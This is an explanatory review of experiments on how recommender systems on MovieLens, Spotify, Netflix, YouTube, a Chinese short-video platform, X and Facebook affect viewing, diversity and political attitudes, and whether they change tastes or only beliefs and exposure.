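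Adomavicius and colleagues report a test of seven ways to show predicted ratings. Graphical displays reduced the bias compared with numbers, but none of the seven removed it. Lists of recommended items without ratings produced no detectable bias, so a service that only arranges titles in rows may avoid the problem. Another option is to correct ratings already known to be biased, and *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* explores an algorithm for doing this.

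Even after engineers correct the anchor, the data have a gap, because users mostly rate what the system has shown them. Engineers can partly compensate by giving more weight to ratings they were unlikely to observe. A rating the system had a one in ten chance of collecting, for example, counts ten times. The method depends on good estimates of those chances, and a few heavily weighted ratings can make the results unstable.

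### Exposure and information on MovieLens

A recommendation can lead someone to watch a film by bringing it to their attention or by persuading them that they will like it. Comparing recommended films with other films can't separate these effects. It also can't show how much recommendations increase viewing, because the system recommends films it predicts the user will like, and people would watch more of those than of other films even without a recommendation.

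*The Economics of Recommender Systems* (Aridor, Kluver and colleagues, 2022) reports a preregistered experiment on MovieLens, a noncommercial website that recommends films but does not show them. The researchers recorded their hypotheses and main analyses in advance. For each of more than 1,000 users, they took the 750 films the system rated most suitable and divided them at random into three groups with similar predicted ratings. They left the control films alone. For the exposure-only films, they used surveys to ask users how good they expected a film to be and how sure they were. These questions made users think about a film without suggesting that it was a good match. The recommendation films could appear both in the surveys and among the site's recommendations.

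Over six months, users watched 1.2% of the control films, 1.4% of the exposure-only films and 3.0% of the recommended films. Exposure alone raised viewing by 0.2 percentage points and recommendation raised it by 1.8, so most of the effect of recommendation came from something other than bringing the film to mind.

The surveys suggest that recommendations worked by giving users information. Users were more likely to watch films they expected to be good and felt sure about. When they had been very unsure about a film, a recommendation made them surer and moved their expectations towards the site's prediction. It changed little when they already had a firm opinion. Recommendations also led people to look for more information. Users visited the details page for 1.2% of control films, and the rate was 4.5 percentage points higher for recommended films, while exposure alone had no effect. Those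 who read the details then revised their expectations further.

The comparison may overstate the role of information. A recommended film can appear on the site repeatedly, with a link to its details, whereas a survey question is a brief reminder, so some of the gap between 1.4% and 3.0% could come from extra exposure. The comparison could also understate the role of information, because the researchers could measure revised beliefs only for films that users had not yet watched, and so missed the cases where a recommendation was most convincing.

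Aridor and colleagues also found signs that watching a film teaches people about similar ones. They found no such effect when people were recommended a film but did not watch it. Someone who enjoys a first Korean thriller may then watch five more because they now know what to expect, and in a viewing log this would look like a new taste.

### Variety within and across listeners

If people learn what they will like from recommendations, those recommendations might broaden what they listen to or keep each person within a narrow range. Researchers measure both individual diversity, which is the variety in one person's listening, and aggregate diversity, which is the variety across all listeners. Suppose four people each listen to a different podcast, A, B, C or D, and a recommender persuades all of them to listen to A and B instead. Individual diversity rises because each person now hears two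 podcasts instead of one, but aggregate diversity falls because the group hears only two podcasts instead of four. A recommender could also do the reverse, by giving each person more of one thing and different people different things.

The opposite pattern appeared on Spotify in 2019. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, by David Holtz and colleagues, reports a field experiment with 852,937 paying users in 17 countries who had never streamed or followed a podcast on the service. Everyone saw a shelf of ten podcasts on the app's home screen. A neural network chose the podcasts for one group using each person's music history and demographic details. The other group saw the podcasts most popular with people of their age, gender and country. Over two weeks, personalisation raised podcast streams by 28.90%. Individual diversity was 11.51% lower in the personalised group, and aggregate diversity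 was 5.96% higher.

To measure individual diversity, Holtz and colleagues used Shannon entropy, calculated from the share *s* of a person's streams in each of 13 categories, such as comedy or true crime:

*H* = −Σ *s* ln *s*

Someone who splits their listening equally between comedy and news scores 0.69. Someone who streams comedy nine times for every one stream of news scores 0.33, and someone who streams only comedy scores zero.

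The fall in individual diversity is weaker evidence than the rise in streams. The researchers measured diversity by entropy, which is zero for people who stream nothing, so they compared only those who had streamed at least one podcast. They warn that this comparison is not causal. Personalisation brought in many people who would otherwise have streamed nothing. These newcomers streamed about 1.5 podcasts each, while people who would have listened anyway streamed slightly fewer than they would have without it. Someone who has tried one comedy podcast also has an entropy of zero, however broad their tastes, so the lower average could come partly from newcomers who had only just started and need not mean that anyone's listening narrowed. When the researchers included everyone, the measured effect on diversity was positive.

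Other studies have found conflicting effects on diversity. Holtz and colleagues cite an experiment by Lee and Hosanagar in which recommendations left individual diversity unchanged or slightly higher but reduced aggregate diversity. They also cite an experiment by Claussen and colleagues in which personalisation on a news website reduced individual diversity. Holtz and colleagues also describe a 2020 study of Spotify logs by Anderson and colleagues, which found that people listened more diversely when they chose for themselves than when an algorithm chose. Those whose listening became more diverse over time did so by moving away from algorithmic listening. People with broader tastes may prefer to search for themselves, so these logs do not show that the algorithm narrowed anyone's taste. Listeners with diverse habits were also less likely to leave Spotify, which gives the company a reason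 to value variety.

More recent evidence from Netflix shows less of a conflict between the two kinds of variety. In the test with 8.5 million users, Netflix compared a recommender frozen at the start with one it kept improving for 60 days in early 2025. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* reports that users with the improved version played 1.2% more distinct titles, and that viewing across all users became slightly less concentrated. The number of titles is a rough measure of individual diversity, though, because ten crime dramas count as much as ten titles from different genres. The two companies' comparisons also differed, since Spotify tested personalised recommendations against popular ones, while Netflix tested a good personalised system against a slightly better one.

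### What Netflix's recommendations add

Comparing two good systems can't show how much a service would lose without personalisation. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, estimated this with a model of 2 million US Netflix users choosing among about 7,000 titles. On each day, a user either watches one title or watches nothing. The value of title *j* to user *i* on day *t* is

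value = *A*ᵢₜ · *B*ⱼ + bonus + chance

*B*ⱼ is a list of numbers describing the title, and *A*ᵢₜ is a list of numbers describing the user's tastes. The model learns *B*ⱼ from who watches what, and calculates *A*ᵢₜ from everything the user has watched so far. The bonus applies only if Netflix recommends the title, and its size depends on the title and where the title appears on the page. Watching nothing has a value of zero, apart from random variation.

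The bonus is hard to separate from taste because Netflix recommends titles to people who probably want them already. But Netflix varies some recommendations at random in order to learn, so users with similar histories may see different titles. If those who see a title watch it more often than those who don't, the model attributes the difference to the bonus. The researchers checked the model against an experiment with eight groups of about a million users each, in which Netflix showed some kinds of titles more and others less. The model's predictions of where the displaced viewing would go had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual results.

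They then simulated three simpler recommenders. The first picks titles at random, and the second shows everyone the most popular titles. The third uses matrix factorisation, which predicts tastes from patterns in past viewing and which Netflix relied on about ten years earlier. Engagement here is the chance that a user watches anything on a given day. Concentration is the sum of the squared viewing shares of all titles, which rises when a few hits dominate.

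| Replacement recommender | Change in engagement | Change in concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Random | −16% | −2.5% |
| Most popular titles | −12% | +42.5% |
| Matrix factorisation | −4% | +37.5% |

These losses look small given that recommendations drive about 80% of viewing hours on Netflix, according to *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*. The model predicts that with random recommendations, people would still watch something on 84% as many days. Much of the viewing that starts from a recommendation would apparently happen anyway, because people would search for something or watch a different title. Zielnicki and colleagues think the losses would be larger than the model predicts, because users would come to trust a poor recommender less. Most of the researchers worked for Netflix and had a financial stake in it.

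The model also divides up the reasons why people watch recommended titles. An invented example shows how. Take one title, a bonus of 1.1, and two viewers who can watch it or watch nothing. The title's value to an average viewer, before any bonus, is −3, and its value to a viewer whom Netflix would target is −1. The model's formula gives these chances of watching:

| | Not recommended | Recommended |
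|---|---|---|
| Average viewer | 4.7% | 13.0% |
| Targeted viewer | 26.9% | 52.5% |

The gap between 4.7% and 52.5% is 47.8 percentage points. Selection accounts for 22.2 points, because the targeted viewer was more likely to watch anyway. Exposure, the effect of the recommendation on an average viewer, accounts for 8.3. The remaining 17.3 come from targeting, the extra effect on someone who was already closer to watching. For real Netflix titles, selection accounts for 51.3% of the gap, exposure for 6.8% and targeting for 41.9%. Targeting matters most for moderately popular titles, which appeal strongly to some people who might not find them on their own.

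The targeting figure depends heavily on the model's formula. The model gives each title the same bonus for every user, so targeted viewers respond more only because they start closer to the point of watching. If some people trust recommendations more than others, the true split could differ. The experiment tested predictions about titles and about watching nothing, so it supports the split only indirectly.

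### Why more viewing may not mean more welfare

In the example, the targeted viewer values the title at −1, below the zero for watching nothing. The recommendation bonus raises this to 0.1, so, leaving chance aside, the viewer watches. Whether this is good for the viewer depends on what the bonus represents. If the recommendation gave them accurate information, such as that people with similar tastes loved the film, then −1 was an underestimate and they gain by watching. If they watched only because of a large picture at the top of the screen, the viewing data would be the same, but they gave up an evening they would have valued more.

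In Bernheim and Rangel's terms, information changes the options *X*, while prominence is an ancillary condition *d*. Zielnicki and colleagues combine the two in one bonus, which is why they decline to make precise claims about users' welfare. They expect happier customers to stay subscribed but did not measure happiness or subscriptions.

In Netflix's 60-day test, viewing hours rose by 0.37%. Users watched 1.3% more titles for at least 30 minutes, or to the end if shorter, and gave 0.57% more thumbs up. These totals suggest that people found more things they liked. But the share of plays that reached 30 minutes fell slightly, as did the share that earned a thumbs up, probably because better recommendations led people to try extra titles they were less sure about. The ratio of positive to negative ratings did not measurably change. After allowing for the extra titles, the researchers could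 not tell whether the newly chosen ones were better or worse matches. Ratings and viewing time also don't measure what people would otherwise have done with the time.

Experimenters can measure welfare more directly if they assign the tastes themselves. Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto (2026), in *Beyond the Stars*, did this in a preregistered online experiment by setting how much money each product was worth to each participant. When everyone had the same tastes, average ratings helped people choose and raised their earnings. When tastes differed, average ratings did not change overall earnings but favoured whichever type of consumer the early ratings happened to suit. Ratings from people of the same type restored the benefit, as did algorithmic recommendations. This supports the case for personalisation where tastes differ, but only when those tastes are fixed, since participants could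 not come to value a product more by seeing it often.

Most of these studies also treat the available songs and films as fixed. Schnidman (2025) is modelling what happens to listeners' welfare when music producers redesign their songs to suit Spotify's recommender. A recommender could work well for listeners with today's catalogue and still lead producers to make songs that listeners like less.

### Changed taste, changed belief or more exposure

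None of these experiments shows that a recommender changed someone's underlying taste. The rating experiments changed what people reported and what they would pay. A predicted rating shown after the episode had about as much effect as one shown before it, so the simplest explanation is that people were unsure how many stars to give and used the prediction as a guide. The MovieLens results point to changed beliefs, with a smaller contribution from exposure. Netflix's 60-day test changed which titles people saw, but the researchers did not test what users would choose after returning to the old recommender.

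The Netflix model can't distinguish new interests from old ones either, although it updates its estimate of a user's tastes after every title. If it gives baking more weight after a user watches three baking shows, the user could have just developed the interest or had it all along. Zielnicki and colleagues set out to predict how choices develop and did not try to separate these two possibilities.

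Spotify's podcast experiment comes closest to showing a lasting change. The shelf disappeared as soon as a user streamed or followed any podcast, and personalisation also affected streams from parts of the app that the experiment had not changed, so some influence outlasted the recommendation. But someone who finds a good history podcast may look for the next episode without having developed a new taste for history, and habit could have the same effect over two weeks. A stronger test would personalise recommendations for one group for several months, then give everyone the same unfamiliar podcasts and the same information about them. If people who had spent those months listening to history podcasts chose and enjoyed new history podcasts more than the others did, even after a break, changed taste would be the better explanation. A lasting dislike would also be evidence of changed taste, though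 Knight's model of boredom suggests that too much repetition could produce a temporary one.

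## YouTube: whether the feed leads viewers or follows them

Someone who watches forty far-right videos in a month may have gone to YouTube looking for them, or may have clicked on whatever appeared beside the last video. The viewing history would look the same either way, because it reflects both what the person wanted and what the site offered.

Panel studies, which follow real people's browsing for months, have generally suggested that viewers' own preferences drive what they watch more than the feed does. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube’s recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2024) cites panels in which people's viewing of radical videos did not rise over time on average and closely matched what they looked at elsewhere on the web. But panels do not record the videos that YouTube offered and people ignored.

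Audits collect the missing recommendations by using automated accounts, known as sock puppets, that click by a fixed rule and log what YouTube suggests. *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon and colleagues, 2023) found mostly like-minded suggestions. For sock puppets with a very left-wing history, about 16% of top recommendations were right-wing or very right-wing. For those with a very right-wing history, about 8% were left-wing or very left-wing. An audit can't show whether the recommender made anyone's viewing more partisan, because it doesn't compare the sock puppet with a real person.

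### Bots with a real viewer's history

Hosseinmardi and colleagues combined the two approaches. They started with Nielsen's records of desktop browsing by a panel of 87,988 Americans, and took 24,871 histories, each a sequence of 120 videos, from the 4,583 people who had watched at least 140. Only 1.12% of the histories fell into the far-right group, so the researchers oversampled it. Their final sample had 93 far-right histories, divided into low, medium and high, and 32 centrist ones.

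For each history, four bots logged in to separate YouTube accounts and watched the person's first 60 videos in order, so YouTube had the same information about all four. For the next 60 videos, the control bot watched what the real person had watched, while three "counterfactual bots" ignored the person's later choices. One always took the top video in the sidebar, one picked at random from the first 30 sidebar videos, and one picked at random from the first 15 on the homepage. The researchers ran each set two or three times because YouTube's recommendations vary even for identical accounts.

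They scored each video by its channel's politics, with negative numbers for the left and positive numbers for the right. The average score was zero and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 0.08. Their estimate of the person's own preference is a subtraction:

preference = score of the control bot's videos − score of the counterfactual bot's videos

A positive result means the person chose more right-wing videos than the recommender would have supplied. For centrist viewers the gap was small. For far-right viewers, all three counterfactual bots ended up with videos more moderate than those the person had watched, and the gap widened with the share of far-right videos in the history. In the fitted equation for the top sidebar video, the gap starts at 0.029, rises by about 0.003 for each far-right video among the first 60 and falls by about 0.001 for each centrist one. Someone with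 20 far-right and 10 centrist videos would have a gap of about 0.08, or one standard deviation. Individual results varied widely around this equation. The gap did not change as the bots watched more videos, which counts against the idea that following recommendations leads to ever more extreme videos. A further experiment with far-left histories gave similar results.

These findings are consistent with the audit, because a feed can offer mostly like-minded videos and still be milder than what a committed partisan would pick. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (2023) uses a simulation to show how this can happen. Users who followed recommendations blindly ended up with niche content, but users who chose by their own preferences rarely chose it. They also watched less on extreme topics than they would have without a recommender.

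One weakness of the subtraction is that the control bot replayed choices a real person had made while YouTube was recommending videos to them. If that person discovered a far-right channel through the sidebar in 2021 and visited it daily in 2022, the method would count the daily visits as the person's own preference. The method compares following recommendations blindly with using them selectively, so it doesn't show what people would watch without a recommender.

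### How quickly the recommendations change

A second experiment tested what happens when a viewer's behaviour changes. Bots watched 30 or 120 videos from the history of someone who watched a medium or high amount of far-right content, then switched to a centrist's history. Within about 30 videos, the sidebar recommendations looked like those of a centrist with no far-right past. Hosseinmardi and colleagues call this delay the recommender's "forgetting time", and it was about the same after 120 far-right videos as after 30. The homepage changed more slowly. Its average score also became roughly neutral after about 30 videos, but a few far-right suggestions still appeared 90 videos after the switch, and a longer far-right history slowed the change.

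In this experiment the feed followed the viewer. But if the feed responds the same way in the other direction, a person who watched 30 far-right videos out of curiosity might soon have a feed of similar videos.

The results describe one version of YouTube. The histories date from October 2021 to December 2022, and the bots ran in early 2023, compressing months of viewing into two or three days. YouTube had already changed its algorithm in 2019, which it says cut watch time of borderline content and harmful misinformation by 50% to 70%. Nobody outside the company can rerun the earlier system, so the study can't settle whether critics were right about it. YouTube has changed again since the study. *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) describes a system now in use there in which a large language model, trained partly on watch histories, generates the list of candidate videos. The 30-video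 figure, which never covered phones, may no longer hold.

The bots also had no preferences, so they could switch from far-right to centrist videos without missing the old ones, and watching 60 recommended videos could not give them a taste for more. The study therefore tests whether YouTube recommends more partisan videos than people choose, but not whether watching recommended videos changes what people want.

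### People using altered recommenders

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a site that looked like YouTube and filled it with real videos and recommendations. They ran four preregistered experiments, one about gun control and three about the minimum wage, with a combined 8,883 participants.

In the first three, participants watched an opening video and then chose each later one from four recommendations, watching up to five in all. For some participants, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video just watched, while for others the recommendations were split evenly between the two sides. Participants answered questions about the policy a week before the session and right after it. Sessions averaged 23 minutes.

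Compared with the balanced list, the slanted list raised the share of liberal videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered the share that conservatives chose by 12 points. Much of this may reflect which videos were available. Someone who starts with a liberal video and picks at random from the slanted list has a 75% chance of choosing another liberal one. Each new list slants toward the latest choice, so the chance of picking a liberal video falls to 62.5% on the second pick, then to 56% and 53%. The average is about 62%, which is 12 points above the 50% expected from a balanced list. Conservatives' choices therefore shifted about as much as random picking would have shifted them, and liberals' choices shifted half as much.

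Political attitudes hardly changed. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), most effects of the slanted list were too small to distinguish from zero. The two exceptions came from the same minimum-wage experiment, where slanted recommendations moved conservatives 0.03 to the right and moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05 to the right. In the gun control experiment, the largest effect on conservatives consistent with the data was 0.04, equivalent to 16% of them moving up one level on every five-point question. The fourth experiment removed choice and showed people fixed sequences of videos. Whether the videos became increasingly extreme made no detectable difference to viewers' attitudes.

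Liu and colleagues stress that they can't rule out effects from months of viewing, or effects on a small group of susceptible people. Their recommendations also didn't use anyone's viewing history. And an opinion about the minimum wage is different from a taste for videos about it. A participant could leave with the same opinion but a new taste for angry commentary, and the survey wouldn't detect that change.

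*Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube* (Yu, Haroon and colleagues, 2024) reports a longer experiment on YouTube itself, in which 2,142 frequent users installed a browser extension for a month. For two of those weeks, one group's extension played videos from reliable, politically balanced news channels in a hidden tab. YouTube logged these videos as watched, although the users had not chosen them. It then recommended more news to these users, and they watched more of it. A second group saw a banner about the benefits of news, which had no detectable effect on what they watched.

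Here the feed led the users, who watched more news when it appeared even though their interests had given YouTube no reason to recommend it. Yu and colleagues also found that recommendations affected later viewing more strongly than viewing affected later recommendations. As in the shorter experiments, the extra news did not measurably change political attitudes. Hosseinmardi and colleagues' results are compatible with these findings, since a person can have firm political tastes and still watch some news because it is on the homepage.

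### A sleep reminder that kept people watching

When people in Yu and colleagues' experiment watched a recommended news video, the log also recorded that real viewing, which could lead to more news recommendations. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, examined this kind of feedback loop in a randomised experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms.

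From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the platform ran a campaign to reduce late-night use. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers to go to bed. For a random 10% of users, the platform raised these videos' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. until one appeared in the user's feed. The change was tiny, since a typical user's feed has about 400 videos a day. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users from the 10% group with 100,000 others.

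About 18% of the first group received a reminder, against 2% of the second. During the campaign, late-night use was 14.75% higher in the first group than in the second, and total use was 2.18% higher. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher eight weeks after the campaign. Games' share of the feed was almost 4% larger in the first group, both during the campaign and over the following eight weeks, while books' share was 2.4% smaller. In general, recommendations rose most for subjects that had often appeared alongside celebrity videos in people's feeds before the experiment.

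The researchers' explanation is that the platform had underestimated some users' interest in celebrity entertainment. It rarely showed them any, so it collected little evidence of its mistake. In their model, the system revises its estimate of a user's interest like this:

new estimate = (1 − ω) × old estimate + ω × true interest

The weight ω is larger when the data are more informative. The system changes the feed only if the estimate moves far enough to make an update worthwhile. Suppose it gives celebrity videos 20% of the feed, the user would like 60%, and it ignores changes of 10 points or less. With routine data and an ω of 0.1, the estimate rises to 24% and the feed stays the same. If the campaign raises ω to 0.5, the estimate reaches 40% and the feed changes, even after the campaign has ended.

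Luo and colleagues inferred this process from its results and did not observe the algorithm updating. Their explanation fits well with the finding that live-stream viewing, which the short-video ranking does not control, did not change, so users had probably not just become fonder of the app. The evidence is weaker for the model's prediction that the largest changes would occur among users who already had a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates follow that pattern, but the differences between groups are not statistically significant. Late-night habits could also explain part of the lasting increase, and people who watch at 2 a.m. may get a different mix of videos anyway.

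The model also assumes that a user's true interest is fixed, so it excludes the possibility that the campaign gave people a new taste for celebrity videos. The researchers did not measure welfare. They describe the later feed as better matched to users' preferences, but the platform had launched the campaign because it considered this kind of viewing unhealthy.

### Why a short test misses the loop

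An experiment that measures only the immediate response to a changed feed misses what happens when the system learns from that response and changes the feed again. Liu and colleagues' site did not learn from its participants, so this feedback loop could not continue. Hosseinmardi and colleagues let YouTube adapt to the bots, but the bots' preferences could not change in response to its recommendations.

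A one-week test of the sleep reminders would have shown that they were backfiring, but it would have missed roughly 70% or more of the extra viewing, which came after the campaign had ended. Total use was about 2.1% higher in the campaign week and 0.8% to 1.0% higher in each of the next six weeks. Someone who saw only the first week might also have attributed the whole effect to the celebrities' appeal and expected it to end when the videos did.

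Short tests usually show the correct direction of a change's long-term effect. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where experts from 15 online platforms and four universities largely agreed that effects rarely reverse over time. In 200 Netflix tests, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. There are exceptions, particularly when a platform changes how it ranks content quality. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and exceeded that of a comparison group. The reversal alone doesn't show whether the viewers had adjusted, the algorithm had, or both.

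Longer tests help but bring other difficulties. Effects may persist for reasons besides the algorithm's learning, such as the accounts people have started to follow. This matters for interpreting the experiment on X. Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* reports that its effects lasted after users returned to a chronological feed. The comparison group can also change, because platforms often train one system on everyone's data. What the system learns from the treated users may then alter the other users' feeds and make the measured difference too small. Luo and colleagues think this happened to some extent in their experiment. Keeping the two groups' training data separate would prevent it, but Sigerson and colleagues point out that the algorithm might then behave differently in the test than after launch.

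## X: political views after the algorithm is switched on and off

In the YouTube experiments, altered recommendations hardly changed anyone's political attitudes. But in a longer experiment on X, formerly Twitter, users who switched to the algorithmic feed for seven weeks became more conservative on several current issues, according to *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026). Users who switched away from it did not become more liberal.

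### Two experiments in one

In 2023, X offered two feeds. The "Following" tab was a chronological feed of posts from followed accounts, newest first. The "For you" tab, the default, used an algorithm that added posts from other accounts, moved some posts up and hid others. Anyone could change tabs, so Gauthier and colleagues could run an experiment without X's cooperation. They recruited active US users through the polling company YouGov, assigned each person at random to one tab, and offered $2.50 for staying on it and completing a second survey about seven weeks later.

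Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed and 24% used the chronological one. The experiment randomly assigned each participant to one of the two feeds, which produced four groups. Of the people who started on the chronological feed, 626 stayed there and 580 moved to the algorithmic feed. Of those who started on the algorithmic feed, 1,918 stayed and 1,841 moved to the chronological one. Comparing people who moved with people who stayed gives the effect of switching the algorithm on for those who started on the chronological feed, and of switching it off for those who started on the algorithmic feed.

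About 85% of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time. The researchers could check this for participants who installed a browser extension, and 89% of them were on their assigned feed. The main results are intention-to-treat effects, which compare people by the feed they were assigned, whether or not they used it. Such effects normally look smaller when some people ignore their assignment, but adjusting for this barely changed the estimates.

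Of the 6,043 people who completed the first survey, 4,965 completed the second. Dropout was almost equal between the two feeds but 1.8 percentage points higher among people who had to change feeds. This could distort the results if, for example, liberals who disliked the algorithmic feed dropped out and left a more conservative group behind. The researchers recalculated the effects assuming that the extra dropouts had extreme views in one direction, then in the other. They concluded that dropout did not explain their findings.

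### Views after seven weeks

The table gives the average results for each group. The priorities row is a score for how far a participant ranked issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime, above other issues. The other rows are percentages of participants.

| | Stayed chronological | Switched to algorithm | Stayed on algorithm | Switched to chronological |
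|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican priorities | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Consider the Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
| Lack a positive view of Zelensky | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |
| Use X at least as much as before | 76.8 | 82.1 | 80.5 | 78.9 |

Switching to the algorithm raised the priorities score by 4.7 points. It made people 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. These estimates are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of 0.8 to 10.2 points for the Trump question and 1.8 to 13.0 points for the Zelensky question.

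When a survey has many questions, a few may show an effect by chance, so Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions on policy and current events into one index. The index moved 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.21. That would take someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. The change seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly moved. However, the sample was too small to test such differences reliably.

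The algorithm had no detectable effect on which party people identified with or on hostility between supporters of the two parties, and the combined estimate for those outcomes was almost exactly zero. Engagement with X rose by 0.14 standard deviations, but wellbeing did not measurably change.

Among people who switched the algorithm off, the index moved by 0.02 standard deviations, again in the conservative direction, but this was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The sample was three times as large as the one for switching on, which makes this result more informative than most null results. The reported p-value implies a confidence interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06. If switching off had reversed the effect of switching on, the estimate would have been near −0.12.

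The table also shows that people who had just switched to the algorithm ended up with views close to those of its long-standing users, as would be expected if first exposure had a lasting effect. But the researchers did not assign people's original feeds, so the resemblance could also be a coincidence of who chose which feed. They also did not switch anyone to the algorithm and then back, so Scimex's description of effects that lasted after users returned to a chronological feed is an inference from two different sets of people.

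### How an algorithm could leave a lasting mark

The researchers' explanation is that the algorithm shows people posts from political activists, some people follow those activists, and the activists' posts still appear in the chronological feed after the algorithm is switched off.

This would make the effects of switching the algorithm on and off unequal, as an invented example shows. Suppose a user follows 100 accounts that post equally often, and 10 of them belong to activists. The algorithm fills half the feed with posts from followed accounts and half with suggested posts, 30% of which come from activists. Over seven weeks, the user follows 15 of the suggested activists.

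| Stage | Activists' share of the feed |
|---|---|
| Chronological feed at the start | 10% |
| Algorithm on, first day | 20% |
| Algorithm on, after 15 new follows | 26% |
| Algorithm off again | 22% |

An experiment that began at the first stage would record a rise of 16 points. One that began at the third stage and switched the algorithm off would record a fall of 4 points, and researchers might conclude from it that the algorithm mattered little.

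The evidence is strongest for the first step, that X promoted activists. Participants' browser extensions recorded the first 100 posts in each of their feeds, about 268,500 posts per feed type. Activists wrote 22% of posts in the chronological feed and 27% in the algorithmic one, while news organisations' share fell from 27% to 11%. Conservative posts rose from 14.6% to 17.1% and liberal posts from 32.0% to 33.0%. The algorithmic feed therefore moved people to the right while still showing about twice as many liberal posts as conservative ones. The sample had more than twice as many Democrats as Republicans.

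The evidence that people followed these activists comes from 2,387 participants who let the researchers look up their accounts. Only 556 of them had started on the chronological feed. Those who switched to the algorithm followed more conservative activists, by 0.18 standard deviations (interval 0.05 to 0.32). The researchers found no significant difference for liberal accounts. They collected the lists of followed accounts only once, after the second survey, so they rely on random assignment to show that the follows were new. Participants who shared their accounts may also differ from those who did not.

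The chronological feed contains only posts from followed accounts, and people assigned to the algorithm still had one in the other tab. Among participants who started on the chronological feed, conservative accounts' share of that feed after seven weeks was 9.0 percentage points higher for those switched to the algorithm than for those who were not. The two groups did not differ before the experiment. This is good evidence that the algorithm can change what people would see without it, but only 599 participants were running the extension at the end. If the usual quarter of them had started on the chronological feed, the estimate is based on about 150 people, and its interval is wide, from 2.6 to 15.5 points.

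Nobody has tested whether the new follows kept people's opinions from shifting back. The opinions might have lasted seven weeks without any reminders. Researchers could switch the algorithm off for two groups and remove the recently followed activists from one group's feed. If the follows help sustain opinions, that group's views should shift back further than the other group's.

The asymmetry could also come from differences between the people in the two experiments. Those who started on the chronological feed had actively chosen it, and were slightly older, more educated and more likely to use X for hard news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each group to match the other on such characteristics and found the same pattern. They acknowledge that they could not adjust for unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, which might lead people both to choose the chronological feed and to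 react more strongly to losing it.

The effects on feed content were also asymmetric. Switching the algorithm off brought back posts from both liberal and conservative news outlets and reduced posts from liberal activists, but did not significantly change the share of conservative content. Some of these changes may have shifted opinion in opposite directions.

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Before the X experiment, the best-known test of a feed algorithm's political effects had found none. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta during the 2020 US election to move consenting users from the default algorithms to chronological feeds for three months. Platformer's *How the chronological feed is making a comeback* reports that nearly 7,200 people on Facebook and 8,800 on Instagram were moved.

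The switch had large effects on what people saw and did. They spent much less time on both platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil language and more posts from moderate friends. Yet Guess and colleagues detected no significant change in political knowledge, polarisation or other key attitudes.

This experiment only switched the algorithm off. Its participants had already been using the default feeds, and they kept any accounts they had followed or groups they had joined because of a recommendation. Its null result therefore matches that among X users who switched the algorithm off, and neither rules out an effect of switching it on. Hostility between parties did not change in either study.

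Persistent follows are only one possible explanation for the studies' different results. X and Facebook have different algorithms and content, and the experiments were three years apart. Facebook also made temporary emergency changes to its feed around the 2020 election, so for part of the experiment the comparison was not with its usual algorithm. Switching Facebook's algorithm on for people who had never used it would be a better test, but such people were hard to find by 2020.

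Other experiments fit the idea that what remains in the feed matters. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which people left Facebook entirely, losing the accounts they followed as well as the algorithm, and political polarisation fell. They also cite a 2025 study in which a browser extension moved hostile partisan posts up or down within X's algorithmic feed, which changed how people felt about the other party. So changing an algorithmic feed can still shift the attitudes of people already using it, if the change targets the right posts.

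### Changed opinions and changed preferences

Views about Zelensky or a criminal investigation are mainly judgements about people and events. The ranking of policy issues comes closer to a preference, because it concerns what participants want the government to deal with first. But a person's ranking can change even if only their beliefs do. Someone who reads many posts about crime may conclude that crime is rising and move it up the list, while caring about safety as much as before. The survey could not distinguish this from a change in what the person values, but researchers could do so by giving both groups the same crime figures and asking them to rank the issues again.

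The usual test, removing the influence, doesn't answer the question either. People who had switched to the algorithm answered the second survey while they were still supposed to be using it. People who switched it off kept the accounts it may have led them to follow, and no one had recorded their views before they first used it.

The new follows, like the viewing of recommended films, have two possible explanations. The algorithm may have created an appetite for conservative commentary or only served an existing one. The second explanation has some support, because Republicans and independents shifted while Democrats did not, and the effect on the Trump question was concentrated among his more loyal supporters. The algorithm seems to have strengthened existing leanings more than it converted people. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests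 that opinions on current issues shift faster than political identity, which may take much longer than a few weeks to change.

An opinion can matter politically even if it doesn't reflect a deeper preference. A voter who now ranks immigration as the top issue may vote differently even if their party identification and basic values haven't changed, though the experiment did not measure votes.

### One platform in one summer

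The conservative direction of the effect may be specific to X in 2023. Elon Musk bought the company in 2022 but did not endorse Trump until July 2024. Gauthier and colleagues cite earlier research that found the algorithm favoured right-wing content before Musk's purchase, so his ownership cannot fully explain this direction.

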